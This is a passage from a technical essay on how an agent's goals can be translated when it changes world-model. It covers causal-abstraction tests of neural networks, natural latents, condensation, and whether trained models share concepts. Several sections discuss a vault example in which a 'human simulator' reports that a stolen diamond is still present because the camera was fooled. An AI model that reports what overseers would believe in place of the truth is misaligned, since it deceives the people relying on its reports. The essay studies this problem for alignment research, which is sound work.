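This requirement excludes the rock, but a clock with a dial can still meet it for any automaton without inputs. Each dial setting represents a different starting state, and each tick of the clock represents a step. Some dial setting therefore represents each state the automaton could have been in, and the next tick leads to the right successor. Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components, and requires each component to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Constructive abstraction imposes a similar requirement on variables.

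In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system reproduces the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it executes a program. Whether reproducing that sequence would be enough for a mind is still disputed. It isn't enough for an agent that has to plan, because planning means comparing the results of actions, most of which the agent will never take.

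### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what such a test can show. In one of their tasks, the network must complete a sentence that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person introduced.

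The test is a swap:

1. Run the network on two sentences and use an alignment map to rewrite the activations of one layer as a new set of numbers.
2. Copy the numbers that are supposed to represent the variable from one run into the other.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The alignment map must be reversible, and researchers train it so that as many swaps as possible give the correct result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on test examples that give the correct result.

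Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For each layer and each possible answer, some activations in that layer produce that answer.
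- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof uses the fact that a single real number can hold unlimited information. The alignment map rewrites the activations so that each new number alone identifies the complete original state of the layer. We can then look up the value of any of the algorithm's variables in a table from one number. If a swap mixes numbers from different runs into a combination that no ordinary run produces, we can define the map to convert it into unused activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused activations, because uncountably many activations produce each answer and there are only countably many swaps.

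This map is as contrived as Putnam's, but it gives the right result for every swap of values that the network can produce. A test based on interventions therefore can't detect that the map is contrived. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so nobody could build the map exactly as in the proof. Sutter and colleagues ran experiments to see whether they could learn such maps in practice.

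### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The experiments compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, the linear map rotates or reflects the space of activations, and the non-linear map is a reversible neural network.

In Sutter and colleagues' first task, a small three-layer network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. The trained network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. One candidate algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, it fitted the first layers well but the third much worse, which might suggest that the equalities are no longer present in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. With the most complex maps, the fit was over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights. But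 an algorithm that only copies the first vector before computing the answer stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

The experiments on sentences about two people used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, and lower accuracy on the two smallest models after training. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The theorem assumes the network can do the task, so these results go beyond it. An untrained model hasn't learned who gives things to whom, so the alignment map must have learned it.

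Linear maps gave more informative results. On the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100 per cent only after full training. A linear map can't rewrite activations in the way the proof requires. But its accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network represents things linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite research in which language models represented the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a linear map fails on the third layer, the network may have discarded the information or stored it in another form. Finding a non-linear map that succeeds doesn't settle which, because one might exist in either case. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but admit that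 they can't justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case. Lang and Forré's proposal for learning values from a network's activations also depends on the assumption of linearity.

### An exact map to a missing lamp

A state map can also fit perfectly when nothing in the new model corresponds to the agent's goal. Suppose the earlier agent with the colour-blind camera, who prefers a red light to a green one, can either press the switch that swaps them or leave it alone. The agent then learns that there is no lamp, that the switch advances a counter, and that a fault makes the camera always show the same picture.

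Let φ map even counts to red and odd counts to green. Pressing the switch turns red to green in the old model and even to odd in the new one. Leaving the switch alone changes nothing in either model, and the picture is always the same. The map is exact for every action, so the agent will try to keep the counter even.

Such maps exist whenever the new model's states record all the agent's past actions and the observations never vary. We can map each record to the old model's prediction after those actions, starting from any belief. Another action adds one entry to the record and one step to the prediction, so acting and translating give the same result in either order. This works for any old model, even one unrelated to the world.

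Interventions can rule out some wrong maps if we know which interventions in the two models correspond. In the vault, suppose the machine can remove the diamond while a picture covers the camera, and that this corresponds to the same action in the person's model. The person's model then predicts "no diamond", but the human simulator still answers "diamond", so its error is 1. The direct translator correctly answers "no diamond", although it has an error of 0.99 for what the camera shows.

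In Beckers and Halpern's definitions, the map determines which interventions in the two models are paired. The human simulator therefore pairs changing the camera's picture with changing the diamond, and it passes for every intervention that sets the picture. Rubenstein's definition requires only that some pairing exists, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) tests a particular translation of states and a particular translation of interventions. De Blanc pairs actions using the agent's body, which stays the same. For other interventions, someone has to specify which change in the new model counts as removing the diamond, and that is already part of the translation.

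### Can we justify a limit on the map?

One reason to limit a map's complexity is that complex maps may merely memorise. Sutter and colleagues tested their language-model maps on names that didn't occur in training, and accuracy was low. Requiring a map to work on new cases is as reasonable here as for any scientific theory, and it would exclude many look-up tables. But it wouldn't exclude the map from the counter to the lamp, which is very simple and works for every new count.

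We might instead limit the computation that a map performs. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on "implement" any program if each integer N stands for the program's Nth step. The map just lists the steps, so the integers contribute nothing. The post uses computational complexity theory to distinguish such maps from genuine ones. This is a good objection to translating records of actions by running the old model. But a correct translation can also require a lot of computation. Finding a diamond in a description of quantum particles might take far more computation than anything the old model did, so a strict limit could exclude the map we want.

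Any measure of complexity also depends on the language chosen. If we relabel a network's activations with a non-linear function, maps that were linear generally stop being linear. A network's neurons at least provide a natural set of coordinates, but a new physical theory may have several equally natural sets of variables, and a map that is simple in one may be complicated in another. De Blanc wanted φ not to depend on labels.

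Even with a fixed language, we have to decide how much extra error to accept for a simpler map. Researchers who train small programs to read information from networks have faced the same question, and Sutter and colleagues say those researchers never settled it. One of the methods Sutter and colleagues list, minimum description length, measures both the map's complexity and its error in bits. We add the bits needed to describe the map to the bits needed to correct its predictions, and choose the map with the smallest total.

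Suppose the direct translator in the vault takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human simulator. The diamond is gone, but the camera still shows it. The person expects the camera to be right 99 times in 100, so if their model treats the frames as independent, each frame adds log₂ 99, or about 6.6, more bits to the direct translator's total than to the human simulator's. After sixteen frames, the human simulator has the smaller total, and the gap grows with every further frame. To keep the direct translator, we would have to give the camera's evidence less weight, and we would only do that if we already suspected the camera.

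## Conditions that guarantee a translation, 2025 to 2026

So far we have started with two models and looked for a map between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with one model and ask which of its hidden variables must also appear, in some form, in every other model that makes the same predictions. An agent whose utility function depends only on such variables would know before changing models that a translation exists.

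The setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to the same data but explain the data with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice can stand for the agent before it changes its model, and Bob for the agent afterwards. The data must come in at least two parts, such as the readings of two thermometers.

### Mediation and redundancy

A hidden variable mediates between the parts if they are independent of each other once we know its value. The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the others.

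A hidden variable is redundant if any one part of the data is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle shows its colour.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk tell us almost nothing about those in a distant chunk. (Jenner's diagram only required a model to predict its own next state.)

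Not all data have a natural latent. An exact one exists between two parts only if we can calculate some quantity from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Suppose one part is a coin flip and the other is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. We can't determine anything about the flip with certainty from the copy, but the two are not independent, so no variable meets both conditions exactly.

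### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediating variable M determines any redundant variable R. An earlier forum post, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, compares M to a pipe between the parts of the data. Information can pass between parts only through the pipe, so anything both parts contain must also be in the pipe.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof that also covers approximate cases. Write H(R|M) for the uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains when we know M. Write I(X_1; X_2|M) for the number of bits that the two parts still tell us about each other when we know M. Then

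H(R|M) ≤ I(X_1; X_2|M) + H(R|X_1) + H(R|X_2).

To see why, suppose we know M and then learn X_1.

- Our uncertainty about R falls from H(R|M) to at most H(R|X_1), so X_1 has told us at least H(R|M) − H(R|X_1) bits about R.
- X_2 determines R except for H(R|X_2) bits. So X_1 can't have told us more about R than it tells us about X_2, which is I(X_1; X_2|M) bits, plus those H(R|X_2) bits.

Putting the two together gives the inequality. Its first term is the mediation error, and the other two are the redundancy errors. If all three are zero, R is a function of M. Wentworth and Lorell write the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors. Their bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend combining many small observations into a few large groups.

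### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. We flip it 1,000 times and split the flips into two halves. Alice's variable R records whether at least half of the first 500 flips were heads, and Bob's variable M is the bias.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first half of the flips determines R exactly. The second half gives a different answer about one time in forty, usually because the coin is close to fair. On average, the second half leaves about 0.082 bits of uncertainty about R.

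The inequality therefore guarantees that the bias determines R to within 0.082 bits, and the form with 2ε_red gives a bound of 0.164 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through the same example with two batches of 1,000 flips, where the redundancy error is 0.058 bits and their bound is about 0.12 bits. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low remaining uncertainty about R given M implies that some function of M equals R with high probability. It does for discrete variables because, by a standard inequality, the best guess of R from M is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits. In this example, that bound is 4.1 per cent. The obvious translation, "mostly heads if the bias is at least one half", is wrong in about 1.8 per cent of cases. An agent that values mostly heads at 1 and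 mostly tails at 0 and uses this translation would misjudge its expected utility by at most about 0.018.

This is an average over all the coins the agent might have. The mistakes are concentrated among coins within a few percentage points of fair, and for a perfectly fair coin the translation is wrong about half the time. An agent that can choose its coin could end up with one for which the translation is least reliable. Armstrong's measure of a crisis had the same weakness in the example of the rarely pulled lever.

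### Why no weaker condition is enough

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's variable mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable, whatever mediating variable he uses, then hers must be redundant, meaning that each half of the data determines it on its own. To see why, consider a model in which Bob's only hidden variable is a complete copy of the first half. This variable mediates, since someone who already knows the first half learns nothing more about the second by seeing the first again. The first half alone must therefore determine Alice's variable. Bob could instead have copied the second half, so that half alone must determine it too.

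The converse depends on letting Bob use any mediating variable. If we could assume that he doesn't just memorise data, Alice might need less. The converse also assumes that Alice's own variable mediates. Readers point out in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* that she could otherwise choose a constant, which is a function of any variable.

The theorem requires only that the old variable be redundant and the new one mediate, so an agent can carry over a utility function without a full natural latent. In the coin example, R is whether the first half of the flips was mostly heads. Given R, the two halves still share about 2.5 bits of information, so R is far from a mediator. But an agent that wants mostly heads can still carry this goal over to any model that contains the bias.

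### Which goals carry over

So a utility function carries over if it depends only on things that at least two separate parts of the data reveal, and if the new model has a variable that explains how those parts are related. The theorem gives no reason to expect a good translation of any other goal, though one may exist. For example, nothing outside the sealed box shows whether the ball is red or green, and no observation reveals the state of the plant on the distant planet.

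The condition is demanding. If each part of the data determines a variable, the variable is a function of the data, so the agent could have stated its goal in terms of the data from the start. De Blanc wanted to handle goals that cannot be stated that way.

The data can be any quantities that both models predict, not just the agent's own percepts. They could even be the positions of molecules that nobody will measure. A commenter on *Natural Latents* suggests that a machine could collect data that a person never sees, and the person could work out the variable they care about from the machine's hidden variables. The commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining.

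The diamond in the vault may be one of them. Suppose the pedestal has a scale, so the camera and the scale both show whether the diamond is there. If the machine and the person make the same predictions about both instruments, the machine's model must contain whatever the instruments agree on. But if a thief fools both, they will agree that the diamond is there even though it is gone. The theorem then identifies the human simulator's answer rather than the direct translator's. We could count the diamond's own atoms as part of the data only if we had already found them in both models.

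### When the old model predicted wrongly

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the data, but an ontological crisis often starts because the old model's predictions were wrong. According to the forum discussion, the theorems aren't always robust when the predictions only roughly agree.

The conditions can fail even when the old and new models assign nearly the same probability to every event. Suppose a variable has 2^100 possible values, and two parts of the data always give the same value in the old model but give unrelated values one time in a hundred in the new one. No event's probability has changed by more than 0.01, but the redundancy error has risen from zero to about one bit. The error grows without limit as the number of possible values increases.

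But I think the assumption of agreement is stronger than an agent needs, because every term in the inequality can refer to the new model alone. The agent can define R by a rule for reading it from the first part of the data, then check whether the new model predicts that the second part will nearly always give the same value. If so, R is redundant in the new model, and any mediating variable there determines it, even if the old model was wrong about everything else.

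In the example of the room whose walls give their heat back, no exact map existed because the old model was wrong about how fast the room cools. Suppose that two thermometers at opposite ends of the room each take eleven readings before the temperature can change, and that each reading is right nine times out of ten. Let R be "warm" if most of the first thermometer's readings are high. A majority of eleven is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, so the two thermometers almost always agree, and the redundancy error is less than 0.01 bits. The cooling rate doesn't appear in this calculation. The new state must therefore determine warmth almost completely, and it does, since both fast states are warm and the slow state is cold.

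The test also fails, as it should, exactly where the two natural state maps disagreed about how to value speed. In Newton's physics, a roadside camera and an accelerometer give the same speed. In relativity they still agree at everyday speeds, but when the camera gives 0.8c, the accelerometer readings add up to 1.10c, so speed is no longer redundant. Similarly, the third cell of de Blanc's original corridor was redundant because the agent could find it by counting from either end, but in the longer corridor the two counts lead to different cells. The agent can tell from these disagreements that its goal is in doubt, but not which instrument or count to follow.

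An agent might be able to find out whether a translation is guaranteed before it has fully given up the old model. While it is still unsure which of two models is right, it effectively believes a mixture of them. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a variable stays approximately natural as we change the weights in a mixture, it is approximately natural in each model in the mixture.

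The version in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, instead of comparing probabilities. The forum discussion describes this version as more robust to disagreement. It still requires both agents to be explaining the same data.

### Variables that the data never quite reveal

The coin's bias is an awkward case for these definitions, because no number of flips reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser, "stochastic" definition of a natural latent. Under it, each part of the data may leave us uncertain about the variable, as long as the other part wouldn't tell us anything more about it.

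*$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for settling the conjecture that whenever a variable nearly meets the stochastic definition, some function of the data nearly meets the stricter, deterministic one. One reader suggested keeping the variable's first binary digit and discarding the later ones, which are largely random.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a mistake in one of its steps. That October, Lorell proved a version of the step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each of two distributions with their average. It didn't repair the original proof, which used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The translation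 theorem and its converse don't depend on the faulty step.

In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, after spending about a month getting AI models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lorell proved that for any two parts of the data with finitely many values, some function of the data has deterministic errors that add up to at most C times the stochastic errors of any variable, with C equal to 1,771. Readers have since reported proofs that C can be 96, that it can't be below 1.948, and that a similar bound holds for more than two parts. One reader, who had already written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI, confirmed that the proof covers that statement too.

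With C = 96, an agent that wants total deterministic errors below 0.1 bits needs a variable with stochastic errors of about 0.001 bits. The coin's bias has stochastic errors totaling about one bit, because each half of the flips adds about half a bit to what the other half reveals about the bias, however many times we flip the coin. For errors that large, the theorem guarantees only that some function has errors below 96 bits. Even a constant function has an error of 3.4 bits, which is all the information the two halves share.

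One reader hoped for a stronger result, in which the deterministic variable mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy error may grow. A counterexample that another reader obtained from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rules this out. It uses the same coin flip and unreliable copy as before, with a hidden variable that shows the flip one time in a hundred and otherwise stays blank. This variable mediates very slightly better than a constant and has a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic variable can't show the flip only some of the time, so to mediate better than a constant it needs a redundancy error at least a hundred times as large. We can make this factor as large as we like by having the hidden variable show the flip more rarely.

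### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every part of the data reveals, but many things leave traces in only some parts. Suppose two rooms have two thermometers each. The weather contributes 0, 10 or 20 degrees to every reading. Each room's heater adds 5 degrees to that room's readings when on, and each thermometer has its own random error of less than one degree. Each thermometer reveals the weather, but the weather doesn't mediate between all four, because the two thermometers in a room also share a heater. So there is no natural latent for all four.

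Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) handles such cases. In his review, *Condensation*, Abram Demski describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. Its models have a separate hidden variable for each group of observations that share something. Here a model would have one for the weather, one for each heater and one for each thermometer's error. The weather is "above" the heaters because it affects a larger group of observations.

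To score a model on a set of observations, we add up the entropies of all the hidden variables that contribute to the set, taking each variable's entropy given those above it. The total can't be less than the entropy of the observations. If the total equals that entropy for every set, the condensation is perfect. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, this requires that any single observation determine every variable that contributes to it. Our thermometers meet this condition, since a reading of 15.3 is possible only with mild weather, a heater that is on and an error of 0.3.

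The guarantee differs from Wentworth and Lorell's in two ways. First, both agents must have good condensations, so Bob can no longer memorise half of the data. Second, the theorem matches each variable together with all those above it, rather than on its own. Alice's model might have variables for the weather and the room's true temperature, while Bob's has variables for the weather and the heater. Both are perfect condensations. Bob's heater and weather variables together determine the room's temperature, but his heater variable alone doesn't, since a room with the heater off could be at 0, 10 or 20 degrees.

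An agent that wants a warm room can therefore carry its goal over to Bob's model by adding the heater's and the weather's contributions to the temperature. If it had matched "warm room" to "heater on", it would have been satisfied with a room at 5 degrees in cold weather.

When the condensations are imperfect, some of the information in one variable can leak into its neighbours. Eisenstat's general result, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, allows for this. We can look for Alice's variable in a somewhat larger group of Bob's variables, and the theorem limits how much uncertainty about it remains.

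The summary also proves that any natural latent gives a condensation, with up to twice the error. Conversely, any condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, which we can recover from all but one part of the data.

### Do trained models share their variables?

None of these theorems shows that real models contain suitable variables. Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to expect them. Small children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things a word could mean. Neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognise. Researchers have combined parts of separately trained networks into working ones. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks with different designs and training data are converging on similar representations.

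Similar training data may also explain much of this resemblance, since most networks learn from photographs and text that people made. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several vision networks had learned similar detectors for edges and curves, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Such detectors are close to the best way of encoding any image, so we would expect different networks to learn them. Their similarity is much weaker evidence that networks would share a concept such as "diamond". Some neurons in these networks responded to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

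Natural latents also depend on which data we consider and how we divide them into parts. If one network learned only from satellite images and another only from medical scans, their natural latents could have nothing in common. The theorem assumes shared data, so this doesn't contradict it, but it is a reason to doubt that all capable systems will arrive at the same variables.

Testing for convergence is also difficult. After Sutter and colleagues' results on untrained networks, a successful flexible map between two networks would be weak evidence that they share anything. For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) provides part of the missing justification for trusting linear maps more. It assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, and proves that a network's internal representation of a passage is approximately

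f(x) = A · (log-probabilities of the concepts, given the passage) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The theorem has two conditions. The possible next words must differ enough in their effect on the network's predictions to reveal every direction in its representation. The passage must also leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts.

If two networks met these conditions for the same concepts, and neither matrix lost any information, a linear map would translate one network's representations into the other's. But the second condition, like redundancy, restricts the result to things that the data nearly determine. The theorem also assumes that both networks' text comes from the same underlying concepts, which is much of what we wanted to establish.

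In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of its authors says that anyone who tries to apply the work directly to language models is probably very confused about it. Even strong evidence that networks converge would not guarantee a translation for a particular agent's utility function, because two networks can match on nearly all their variables and differ on the one that function depends on.
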